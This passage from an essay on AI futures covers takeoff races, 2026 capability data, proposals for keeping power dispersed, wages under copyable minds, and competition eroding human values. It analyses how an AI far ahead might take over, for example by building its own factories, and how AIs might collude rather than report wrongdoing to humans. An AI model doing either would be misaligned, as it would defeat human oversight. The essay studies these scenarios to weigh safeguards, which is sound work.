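Outsiders might also use force against an AI that was pulling ahead. Hanson pointed out that if a takeoff took two years and became visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of. The history of the atomic bomb supports both of them. The United States hid the project from the public for about three years, but Soviet spies were inside it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the first American test. The United States did not use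 its four-year monopoly to take over the world, but a few bombs would not have been enough to do that, and a superintelligence might be.

### The evidence from 2026

The leading AI models are close in capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 after its release on 9 November, according to Epoch AI (November 2026) in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. That was five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the lead equalled about four months of progress. About a week later, on 17 November, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

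This is the kind of race Hanson expected. However, the index covers publicly available models, and the leading companies have stronger ones they have not released. Two companies can also tie because they spend similar amounts on similar methods, without copying each other. And Yudkowsky's mechanism only becomes dominant once an AI can do most of the research on its successor, so a close race before then is weak evidence about what happens afterwards. Still, in 2008 Yudkowsky thought programmers were unlikely to push an AI smoothly up to human level and beyond without setting off an explosion. AI has so far improved much more smoothly than he expected, which counts against him.

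The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only a few months behind the best public models. Most of them come from China. The short gap is strong evidence that no company can keep a given level of ability to itself for long. But whether a few months matter depends on how fast the leading model is improving.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours. At that pace, a rival three months behind has a little over half the leader's horizon, or about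 15 hours. If the doubling time fell to a week, the same lag would leave the rival with about one eight-thousandth of the leader's horizon. A lag that is harmless today could therefore be decisive if progress sped up, even if copying took no longer than it does now.

Progress does seem to be speeding up. OpenAI published data on how well its base models predict unseen samples of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR (November 2026) calculated from these data that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. This counts against the view that returns diminish steadily. But the data do not show how much of the acceleration came from AI doing research and how much from human ideas or extra spending. They also cover only one company,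 so they cannot show whether it is pulling away from its rivals.

OpenAI's figures on its own research bear more directly on feedback. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (November 2026) estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

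These numbers show that AI already does part of the work of improving AI, which was still speculation in 2008, but not that research goes twice as fast. Even if agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go about 1.9 times as fast, because the remaining 54% would take as long as before. At 90% it would go 10 times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times. Most of the speed-up comes as automation nears completion, so steady progress in automation could produce a sudden jump in the pace of research. Experiments that need scarce computing power would soften the jump.

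Feedback widens a lead only if the leader has better tools than its rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to many of their models because they need the income to pay for chips and data centres, and this helps customers everywhere do research. A company that kept its best model for internal research would be much closer to Hanson's UberTool. The leaders have stronger unreleased models, which suggests that they already do this to some extent.

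Advanced AI systems depend on a few suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. In 2008 Hanson argued that an AI would find it harder to take over unnoticed if manufacturing was spread around the world. Yudkowsky thought a clever AI could order a few proteins by post and use them to build its own molecular factories. Nobody has shown that this is possible, and until an AI can do something like it, even a system far ahead of the others needs other people's factories.

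On present evidence, a single winner looks avoidable but too likely to ignore. A few winners look much more probable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and few others can afford to compete with them. This is far from the monopoly Goertzel warned about in 1996, but three sellers can have considerable market power. With so few companies, a merger, a theft or a breakthrough kept secret could also give one company a large lead.

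### Keeping power dispersed

The science fiction writer David Brin, who took part in the 1998 discussion, wants AIs to police one another. In the *Wired* essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, Brin (2023) proposed that each AI should have a registered identity tied to a particular piece of hardware, even if most of its software ran elsewhere. People and companies could refuse to deal with an AI without such an identity, and an AI would earn rewards for exposing the misdeeds of others. He compares this to hiring a lawyer when you face a clever one. He thinks courts, markets, science and democracy all work by setting powerful people against each other under agreed rules.

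The main objection to Brin's scheme is that it needs the balance of power it is supposed to protect. Only a lawyer skilled enough to recognise another lawyer's tricks can expose them. If one AI moved far ahead, its rivals might not understand what it was doing, and it would no longer need anyone's permission to do business. The scheme is more useful against fraud and sabotage among AIs of similar ability. Even then it might not protect people, since the AIs could find it more profitable to cooperate with one another than to report wrongdoing to humans. Yudkowsky similarly told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs will keep up with one another than that humans will keep up with AIs.

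Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposes changing the technology that surrounds AI. In *My techno-optimism*, a response to Andreessen's manifesto, Buterin (2023) argued for "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and tools for checking disputed claims. Small groups that can protect themselves have less need of a powerful guardian and less to fear from an aggressor. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it to stay independent and decentralised.

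Defences may not improve as fast as AI does. A better air filter stops a virus no matter how clever the virus's designer was, but software that is secure against human attackers may not be secure against a much more capable AI. Defensive research can also help attackers, since a program that finds flaws for defenders to repair will find them for attackers too. D/acc would make it harder to take over the world, as Grace's calculation requires, but it would not slow a leader whose advantage is growing.

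Buterin accepted in January 2025 that defences might not be ready in time. He suggested making AI users, developers and owners legally liable for harm and, if that was not enough, preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI computers would contain a chip that let them run only if several international bodies renewed their approval every week. The approval would cover all machines or none, so no government could exempt its own. This could stop a runaway system if somebody noticed it early enough. But it would work only if nearly every large computer had the chip, so it would need the kind of worldwide control that Buterin had hoped to avoid by building better defences.

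## Whether copying minds would drive incomes down to subsistence

Even if no AI outgrew the others and nobody broke the law, most members of a market society of digital minds could be poor. Robin Hanson argued this in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which appeared in the extropians' own magazine. He supposed that engineers would create uploads before they could design an equally capable AI. An upload can start work as soon as somebody copies it, so the supply of workers can grow as fast as factories build computers. Wages then fall until another copy is barely worth making.

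Hanson seems to have been wrong that uploaded human minds would come before human-level AI. While writing a book on the subject, he told an interviewer that AI might need two to four centuries to match people at most tasks. AI has advanced much faster than that, and nobody has uploaded a human. But the argument about wages depends only on workers being cheap to copy, so it also applies to AIs that can do human jobs.

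### The lawyer who copies herself

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start with nothing. She has no strong feelings about having more people like her around, so she asks only whether the copy's life would be worth living. If contract lawyers earn enough, it would be, even if the copy had to buy its own computer with a loan and repay it from its wages.

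Each copy can then make the same decision, and copying continues until the wage falls to the lowest income that one of these lawyers would accept. Even if most uploads refused to copy themselves on such terms, wages would still fall, because a few willing lawyers who did not collude could supply as many copies as clients would hire. There would be more contract lawyers than ever, many of the earlier ones would be out of work, and a large share of the new ones would be copies of a single person.

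If people's values stayed the same, Hanson thought wages would stop falling above subsistence, because few productive people would create copies to live that poorly. But uploads who accepted low pay would make more copies, the copies would share their preferences, and lenders would look for such people because they would be the most likely to repay. Hanson therefore expected their descendants to dominate the population. He thought the most successful families would spend money only on what kept them productive. He did not expect the descendants to become as poor as possible, since a family that copied itself recklessly would go broke.

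### The cost of one more worker

Hanson gave a formula for the wage in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*:

wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of copies) + the extra pay needed to attract a competitor

Suppose a computer that can run one upload costs $2,000 a year, including power. Training a lawyer costs $1 million, the training lasts ten years, and an extra $200 a year per copy is enough to attract a competitor. Ignoring interest, the wage depends on the number of copies as follows:

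| Copies of the trained lawyer | Training cost per copy per year | Annual wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $102,200 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $3,200 |
| 10,000 | $10 | $2,210 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.10 | $2,200 |

A human lawyer of the same ability would have to work for about $2,200 a year or find something else to do.

The extra pay for competitors could be much larger than $200. If two families of copies each spend $1 million on training and then undercut each other until the wage covers only hardware, neither recovers that money. A second family that foresees this may stay out, which leaves the first free to charge far more. Hanson noted in 1994 that a family might control its own copying to keep its price up, as software companies do. Uploads in trades with few competitors could therefore be well paid, at least until another family learned the trade.

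Uploads could also cut their hardware costs by living for less time. A copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs a third as much computing per working hour as one that also rests for sixteen. Hanson expected most upload workers to be these short-lived copies, though some might instead retire and run very slowly, which would cost little.

### Three weeks to subsistence

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that higher wages lead workers to raise more children, whose competition for work and food pushes wages back down. Incomes have nevertheless risen for two centuries because output has grown faster than population. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) attributed this to two conditions that may not last: many people want fewer children than they could support, and human children take many years to grow up. A population of uploaded minds could double in days or less.

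Suppose average income starts at five times subsistence, the population doubles every week and output doubles every four weeks. Output per head then falls like this:

| Week | Population (start = 1) | Output (start = 1) | Average income (subsistence = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.19 | 2.97 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.41 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.68 | 1.05 |

The society reaches subsistence just after the third week. From then on, the population can grow only as fast as output. Even a society that began at 5,000 times subsistence would reach that point in a little over 16 weeks.

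Factories might be unable to double the number of computers every week. The shortage would protect human workers for a while, because an employer who wanted to replace them with uploads would have to pay high rent for the computers. It would do little for the uploads. If many possible copies compete for a few computers, the rent rises until the computers' owners receive nearly everything a copy earns above the least it will accept.

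### Machines that raise wages and then lower them

Machines have been replacing workers for centuries, yet wages have risen. Hanson explained why in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where he pictured the tasks people do best as high ground and those machines do best as an ocean. As machines improve, the water rises and people lose some tasks, but their remaining tasks become more valuable. Mass-produced cars reduced the incomes of saddle makers and stable hands but raised those of car designers, whose designs now sold in large numbers. If many human jobs lie on a wide plateau, however, a small further rise in the water could flood nearly all of them at once.

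In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson turned this idea into a model. Output *Y* depends on general technology *A*, labour *L*, ordinary computers *M* and all other capital *K*:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^α × *K*^β × *M*^γ

The exponents measure how much each input matters. Ordinary computers make labour more productive, but a machine intelligence counts as labour and competes with people directly. As long as such machines cost more than they could earn, nobody builds them, and wages rise with output per person. Once they become profitable, investors keep building them until a machine worker earns no more than an ordinary computer of the same price. After that, if interest rates are steady, wages fall as fast as computer prices.

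Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year and computer prices halve every two years. Without machine intelligence, output doubles every 16 years, roughly as it does now. With machine intelligence, output doubles about every 18 months, while the wage halves every two years. After ten years, output would be about 90 times as large and the wage would be 1/32 of what it was. People who kept a fixed share of the world's capital would receive about 90 times as much income from it.

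Wages do not always fall in the model. If customers insist that humans perform some services, and that work keeps an exponent of 0.05, human wages rise with output, which then doubles every 27 months. In another version, where machines take over jobs one at a time, wages can also keep rising if people's advantage at the last few jobs is large enough. The model shows what follows if machines can do nearly all work, but not whether people will always be better at something or whether customers will pay for it.

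In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson extended the argument to a whole society of uploads, or "ems". Employers train one em for a job and copy it many times. Supply and demand would determine its wage, but not whether it would be a free citizen or a slave. Hanson told io9 that slavery brings little profit when wages are near subsistence, because keeping a slave costs nearly as much as paying a free worker.

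### Gains from trade without a living wage

A common reply to fears about automation is that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less of other work to do it than someone else would. They need not be better at the task. Suppose an upload and a person can do the following amounts of work in a day:

| | Contracts drafted | Machines repaired |
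|---|---|---|
| Upload | 1,000 | 100 |
| Person | 2 | 10 |

The upload is better at both contracts and repairs, but it gives up ten contracts for every repair, while the person gives up only a fifth of a contract. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in repairs.

Suppose that running another upload costs $1 a day and anyone can add as many as they like. Competition pushes the price of a contract down to a tenth of a cent and the price of a repair down to one cent. The person earns 10 cents a day from repairs, 50 times what contracts would pay, but cannot live on it if a day's food costs $3.

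The result changes if the number of uploads is fixed and demand is high enough that a contract still sells for $1. An upload that switched to repairs would give up $1,000 a day, so it would switch only if a repair paid at least $10. The person could then earn as much as $100 a day. The principle of comparative advantage holds in both cases, but the person can make a living only when uploads are scarce.

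The economist Noah Smith accepts this condition in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He thinks humans can keep good jobs if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting humans, and he favours some restriction on data centres to leave people enough land and energy. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* makes the more hopeful point that, in the simplest models, wages rise because people gain by trading with machines, just as Italians earn more than they would if they were alone in the world. But it allows that wages could fall to zero. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares humans to horses, which people still keep, largely for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before cars.

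### What stays scarce

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025), written for Epoch AI, argues for the claim in its title, using "AGI" to mean AI that can replace people at every kind of work. Such AI adds workers, and each extra worker produces less if land, energy or factories do not keep up. In a production function with exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, a thousandfold increase in the workforce alone reduces the wage to about 6% of its old level. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage falls only by half, and technology that doubled productivity would restore it.

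Barnett thought faster innovation might keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives, but not forever. Even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, land and energy become the limit. In a purely human economy, wages can't stay below subsistence because starvation eventually reduces the number of workers. AIs that need less energy than people remove that floor, because they can keep working at wages that would starve a human. Barnett's personal estimates, which don't come from the equations, were about a one-in-three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100.

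In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion about wages. In his model, AI can eventually do every job, but each job takes computing power, so a worker can earn up to the value of the computing they save a company. As computing power grows, labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero, but workers' total pay is eventually at least as high as before AI.

To see why, imagine moving a small, representative group of workers to a zone without AI. They could produce as much there as they did before AI existed. If their pay outside the zone were lower than that, moving them would increase total output. But the model assumes the economy already produces as much as it can, so their pay can't be lower.

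Restrepo acknowledged that the argument fails if anything besides computing and human skill is scarce. The zone would need land, for example, and the AI economy might have a more profitable use for it. He argued that AI could help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the combined income from wages, land and other resources besides computing would still rise. That would help landowners, but a worker without land could still become poorer.

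Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, considered the benefit to workers "much less assured". They pointed out that Restrepo's result holds only if AI can also replace materials, space and energy. His comparison starts with no automation, but today's workers already benefit from some, so they could lose from the move to full automation. Wages have fallen when machines took over mostly the expert parts of a job. Thompson and his co-authors also expected automation to be slow wherever AI costs more than the worker it would replace.

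Human wages could also fall before AI is better at every task. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which humans keep their advantage in skill but AIs become better at coordinating. At first, small human firms survive beside AI firms. Once AI coordination passes a threshold, AI firms become more productive as they grow, and they undercut the human firms until those firms disappear. Human wages then fall to whatever people could get without those employers. The drop is sudden only in the limit of a very large market. The example shows that even a few human firms can keep wages up by giving workers another place to work.

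Barnett's long-run case seems stronger than Restrepo's, because digital workers and the people they compete with both need land and energy. The timing is much less certain. If technology improves faster than land and energy become scarce, wages could rise for decades before falling.

### Living on capital

In the 1994 article, Hanson expected total wealth to rise, because cheap labour makes land, companies and other property more productive. He never claimed that low wages would make humans poor. People who owned a mixture of such property, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, could lose their jobs and still grow richer, since part of every upload's wage would go towards repaying its loan. Hanson advised readers to diversify their savings and look for ways to trade part of their future wages for other assets.

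The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), thought Hanson's prediction was comforting despite its alarming language. In his view, Hanson's robots would dominate humans no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders. In another Econlib post, Caplan reported that he and Hanson had come close to agreeing. Wages would fall to subsistence for both humans and machines, but humans would still consume well above that level.

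This works only for people who own assets, and only while the law protects their property. If savings grew as fast as output in Hanson's growth model, $10,000 would become about $900,000 in ten years, but only if the owner did not have to spend it on food and rent. The poorer half of humanity owns about 2% of the world's wealth, and many people have no savings at all. Hanson told io9 that humans without assets might or might not receive charity. An average that includes the owners of the data centres is a poor guide to how people without assets would fare.

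Hanson preferred taxing uploads and their copies to banning them, with the money going to those who would otherwise lose. But he noted that if each copy is counted separately, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, because most humans would have far higher incomes than most copies.

### Guaranteed incomes and limits on copying

A government could try to help the copies instead by guaranteeing everyone an income. Bostrom objected that such a scheme would quickly go bankrupt if people could copy themselves without limit, however fast the economy grew. Suppose the scheme costs 0.1% of output at first. If the number of recipients doubles every week and output doubles every four weeks, the scheme would cost more than all output after about 13 weeks. Settling space would not solve the problem, because even a civilisation that spread in all directions at the speed of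 light would gain resources more slowly than an exponentially growing population would use them.

The scheme could survive if it did not pay more for each new copy. The government could, for example, give every original person a fixed sum to share among all their copies, though each share could shrink to almost nothing as the copies multiplied. Or it could allow a new copy only if somebody gave it enough capital to live on, which would keep copies out of poverty by limiting how many copies people could create.

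In a 2006 email debate with Hughes, Hanson argued that such limits would be difficult to enforce. He imagined a businessman called John Smith who needs 10,000 workers. An upload costs $1 a year to run, but the legal minimum wage is $100. Paying legal wages would cost $1 million a year, while 10,000 secret copies of Smith would cost $10,000 plus the expense of hiding them. The copies would probably not report him. To catch him, inspectors might have to check every computer that could run an upload efficiently. Hanson therefore doubted that regulation could raise upload wages to more than about ten times their natural level.

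Hughes replied that people also evade today's minimum wages and taxes, and that governments respond by improving enforcement rather than giving up on the law. Better technology might make inspection cheap. He suggested laws limiting working hours and giving uploads at least 30% of their computing time for themselves. He accepted that such rules would reduce the number of uploads, much as child labour laws and compulsory schooling removed an economic reason to have children.

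Both men agreed that a limit would need global enforcement, since otherwise employers could move to a country without one. Bostrom similarly thought that only a singleton could control the process for long, because a country that restricted copying would fall behind its competitors. The singleton would need the power to inspect and punish everywhere, which many extropians wanted to avoid. Enforcement would probably be easiest at the start, while a few companies still make most of the advanced chips, and much harder once many people can build the hardware themselves.

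### Many poor lives or fewer rich ones

Hughes had called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson replied that he was not a libertarian and was mainly forecasting what would happen with little regulation, which is where economists usually start. Hughes still suspected him of approving, because the 1994 article played down political alternatives. Neither Hanson's approval nor the scenario's unattractiveness would make the forecast wrong. But Hanson had also recommended speeding up uploading and warned against bans, and a forecast alone cannot justify such advice.

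In the debate, Hanson defended the view that creating someone whose life is worth living is good, even if the person is poor. This view makes the scenario look much better. A limit on copying might raise incomes only by preventing most uploads from existing. Suppose a society can have either a million uploads with a welfare of 100 each or a billion with a welfare of 1 each. Total welfare is 100 million in the smaller population and 1 billion in the larger one.

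Anyone who cares only about total happiness should prefer the larger population. The philosopher Derek Parfit called it the "repugnant conclusion" that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. Hanson said it had never seemed repugnant to him. Hughes argued that policy should aim at the happiness of those who will actually exist. He said possible people have no rights, so nobody has a duty to create them, which would mean that limiting copies wrongs nobody.

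Poverty might also be less unpleasant for an upload than for a human. Hanson pointed out that uploads in virtual reality need never feel hunger, pain or disease, and that beautiful surroundings would cost little compared with running the mind. An upload living at subsistence might therefore be more comfortable than many people are now, but it would have little security, because it might lose its computer if it could not pay for it.

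In Hanson's scenario, lenders choose people who value life even when it is hard, and those people then make most of the copies. Nearly all uploads might therefore sincerely say that their lives were worth living. They could be right, but their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems, because it would partly result from this selection.

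## Whether competition would remove what people value

The uploads in Hanson's scenario are poor, but they are people who think their lives are worth living. In his 2004 paper on the future of human evolution, Bostrom argued that competition might eliminate even people like these. A society could keep growing richer and more complex while everything people care about disappeared from it.

Bostrom argued against what he called the Panglossian view, named after the Voltaire character whom Goertzel had brought up against More. This view holds that because evolution has produced minds, language and rising living standards, people can trust it to keep improving things. Bostrom objected that the record may owe a lot to luck. Suppose life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began. Observers would exist only on the other planets, and they would see a history of progress however unlikely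 it had been. He also objected that even a dependable trend can end, which is the subject of most of the paper. He thought nobody had good grounds for ruling out a bad outcome, though he did not predict one.

### Minds that outsource themselves

In one of Bostrom's two scenarios, engineers learn to separate uploaded minds into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard are easier to combine, so they sell better. An upload first rents a module to do its arithmetic, then one to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to examine its goals and run its life. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves may enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and lose ground over time. Eventually there may be plenty of intelligent activity but no conscious beings.

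As with Coase's firms, the cost of dealing with outsiders could limit how far this goes. Bostrom granted that human-like minds might survive because the modules may have to fit one another so closely that a bundle about the size of a person works best. But human minds evolved in brains that nobody could copy or connect by fast cables, and he saw no strong reason to expect their design to remain the best without those restrictions.

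He did not think it would matter if machines replaced biological humans, as long as the machines were conscious. The catastrophe would be a wealthy civilisation with nobody in it to benefit, which he called an "uninhabited society". Most people already value companies and states only for what they do for their members.

Whether competition would remove consciousness depends largely on whether consciousness makes a mind less efficient. When Bostrom's paper was discussed on SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity, Jeff Medina argued that removing experience from a mind would give it no advantage, since blind people have no competitive advantage over sighted ones. Michael Wilson (2004) replied that human subjectivity results from our poor view of our own thinking, and that a mind able to inspect itself fully would get more done with the same computing power. Medina's comparison doesn't show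 what removing experience alone would do, because blindness also removes information. Wilson assumed a theory of consciousness that nobody has established. Until somebody knows which processes produce experience, nobody can work out how much efficiency, if any, a mind would lose by keeping it.

### Work without enjoyment

In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers stay conscious but have nothing to enjoy. People value humour, love, games, art, friendship and sport for their own sake. They have these tastes because they helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a future economy, the most successful worker might work nonstop all its life to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

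Competition could remove what people value even though people today have more leisure than their ancestors. Bostrom attributes this leisure to human desires not having caught up with modern conditions. Somebody who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm or egg banks at every opportunity, but hardly anyone does. Given enough time in a stable environment, people who did want many descendants would become more common. The Hutterites, a religious group that rejects birth control, averaged about nine children per woman in the study Bostrom cites. Among humans this kind of selection takes many generations, but uploads could go through the equivalent in weeks.

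Bostrom considered one reason for hope. Animals and people often do wasteful things to show off. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so it is hard to fake. Music, wit and dancing may have evolved partly for the same reason, and if so, they might survive among uploads as proof of ability.

He doubted it for three reasons. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need because they would reproduce by copying. There may also be more efficient ways to prove a quality. A bank checks whether a customer can repay a loan by looking at account statements rather than an expensive watch, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly. Finally, many displays have no value in themselves. Chiefs of the Kwakiutl, on the Pacific coast of North America, competed for prestige by publicly destroying their own wealth. An economy could be full of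 such displays without producing anything like song.

### A difference of one percentage point

Bostrom contrasted "eudaemonic" agents, who do some things because they enjoy them or find them worthwhile, with agents who use everything they have to multiply. A small difference in spending is enough to separate them. Suppose both groups start with equal wealth and earn 10% a period. The multipliers reinvest all of it. The eudaemonic agents spend a tenth of their income on leisure, so their wealth grows by 9%. After *t* periods, they hold (1.09/1.10)^*t* times as much as the multipliers:

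| Periods | Eudaemonic agents' wealth (start = 1) | Compared with the multipliers' wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 100 | 5,500 | 40% |
| 250 | 2.3 billion | 10% |
| 500 | 5 quintillion | 1% |

The eudaemonic agents never get poorer in this example. Bostrom distinguished this kind of defeat, in which a group's share keeps shrinking, from the usual evolutionary kind, in which the losers run out of resources and die. He thought even a shrinking share would be a disaster, because the multipliers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported lives worth living.

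That judgement depends on resources being limited, because if growth could go on forever, the multipliers' success would take nothing from anyone else. Nobody's physical resources can grow five-quintillion-fold without extending far beyond the Earth, and whatever the multipliers claim first is no longer available to others.

### Why one country could not opt out

A society that foresaw this might try to stop multipliers from appearing. Error-correcting codes could prevent random changes when minds are copied. But minds would also change through learning, self-modification and new combinations of modules. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. Preventing all of this would require a static society in which nobody could experiment, which Bostrom thought undesirable in itself.

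He preferred to change which kinds of agent succeed. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their own faculties. In the example above, a 5% tax on the multipliers' income, paid to the eudaemonic agents, would make both groups grow at 9.5% while they are equally rich.

A believer in spontaneous order would ask why this needs a government, since people who value leisure can already pay for it. Bostrom gave three reasons. Powerful multipliers might steal from the others or influence the law in their own favour. Values might also drift. If more eudaemonic agents became multipliers than the reverse, the eudaemonic population would shrink even with perfect property rights. Finally, the survival of worthwhile lives into the distant future is a public good. A million people might want it, but each would have almost no effect on it, so they would spend their money on something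 else.

Taxing and subsidising can make a society fall behind its neighbours. Suppose a neighbour starts out equally rich, contains only multipliers and grows at 10%. After 500 periods, the taxed society will have only about a tenth as much. Selection now acts on countries instead of individuals, and a government that foresaw this might abandon the subsidy long before its country fell behind. Bostrom therefore concluded that only a singleton, which has no neighbours, could permanently change the outcome.

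He also considered a war in which some eudaemonic agents join the winning side and secure their future through promises that nobody can break. But a victorious alliance bound by such promises would itself be a singleton, and war would be a wasteful way to create one.

Wilson, who agreed that competition within a civilisation was the real danger, wrote that the realities of posthuman existence had "gutted" his libertarian ideals. Bostrom, more cautiously, left open whether anyone should work towards a singleton now, since it might become a permanent tyranny. Bostrom's argument also assumes that a country with a tenth of its neighbour's wealth cannot protect its way of life. Switzerland and many other small countries have long protected theirs, though none has had to while its neighbours' wealth doubled almost 70 times, as it would in 500 periods of 10% growth.

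### Moloch

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, turned this worry into a general account of what is wrong with the world. Moloch is a monstrous god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, and Alexander used the name for any competition that forces people to sacrifice something they all value. If competitors have an opportunity to gain an advantage by giving up a value, at least one will take it. *Notes From Moloch* reproduces the central passage: "Those who take it prosper. Those who don't take it die out." In the end everybody is about as competitive as before but has lost the value.

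Alexander's examples include arms races, farming and scientific research. Zvi counts fourteen of them in *Moloch Hasn't Won*. In the example that bears most directly on markets, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. If they all run filters that cost $300 a month, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches off the filter earns $999 while the rest earn $699, so every farmer is tempted to switch theirs off.

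An economist would recognise the waste as an externality and might suggest that somebody own the lake and charge for polluting it. This works because every farmer prefers $700 to nothing, so all of them would accept a bargain. Bostrom's scenarios are harder because the multipliers lose nothing they want when leisure disappears. The others would have to pay them to slow down or force them to, and both get more difficult as the multipliers' share of the wealth grows.

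Alexander thought several things had kept such races from reaching the bottom. People sometimes have more resources than they need to survive. There are physical limits to exploitation, since even a slave owner has to let slaves sleep. Companies and politicians have to please customers and voters, and people can coordinate. He expected technology to weaken most of these protections. Zvi considers the list incomplete, and the title of his essay points to the counterevidence that people have competed for thousands of years and still have art, friendship and weekends.

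That evidence is useful only if the conditions behind it still hold. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), a post from the same month, Alexander described arguing with Hanson, who did not think a future of competing digital minds would necessarily be so bad. Alexander was "pretty sure" that harsh competition, combined with an ability to edit minds, would remove everything that was not productive, including love, family and hobbies. Nobody in history has been able to edit minds. His remedy, which resembles Bostrom's, is a superintelligent "Gardener" that protects human values from competition everywhere.

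### Three ways to escape

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks how likely an "evolutionary future" is, meaning one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. By this definition, such a future could be good or bad.

Assadi thinks this has happened before. Farming yields more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers were more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Yet early farmers were less well nourished and had more diseases. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi points out that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

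Modern countries often seem to ignore competitive pressure. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi suggests that this freedom may be temporary. People now have much more wealth than they need to survive, and technology changes so quickly that selection has little time to favour the institutions best suited to any one stage. If growth and invention slow down, the pressure could return.

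He names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- **A world government** could ban practices that bring an advantage but that people do not want.
- **Strong coordination** among independent powers could achieve the same by agreement. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves.
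- **A strong advantage for defence** would let a group live as it liked without falling prey to more efficient neighbours. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers could not reach them by sea.

If there is no other way out, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three conditions are absent. Suppose someone gives each a 60% chance of being absent, even if the ones before it are absent too. The result is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. To get it below 1% by relying equally on all three, they would have to think each one about 79% likely. Assadi does not defend any particular numbers. His point is that dismissing the danger requires great confidence about at least part of the distant future. (These figures also assume that humanity survives and AIs do not seize power first.)

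Advanced AI could make coordination easier by enforcing treaties, but Assadi's worry about back doors in a jointly built enforcer applies here too. In 2015 a programming contest asked for software that appeared to check honestly whether an object was a nuclear warhead but secretly cheated. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material, so a country could have got credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

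The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that only these three conditions would help. If the traits people value also make agents more productive, uncontrolled competition could preserve them. In that case, Assadi's figure is too high, by an amount that depends on how useful those traits are.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Bostrom and Alexander wrote mainly about what competition does to individual minds. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that competition could also make economies, states and cultures work against people whose values have not changed, even if no AI rebels or wants power.

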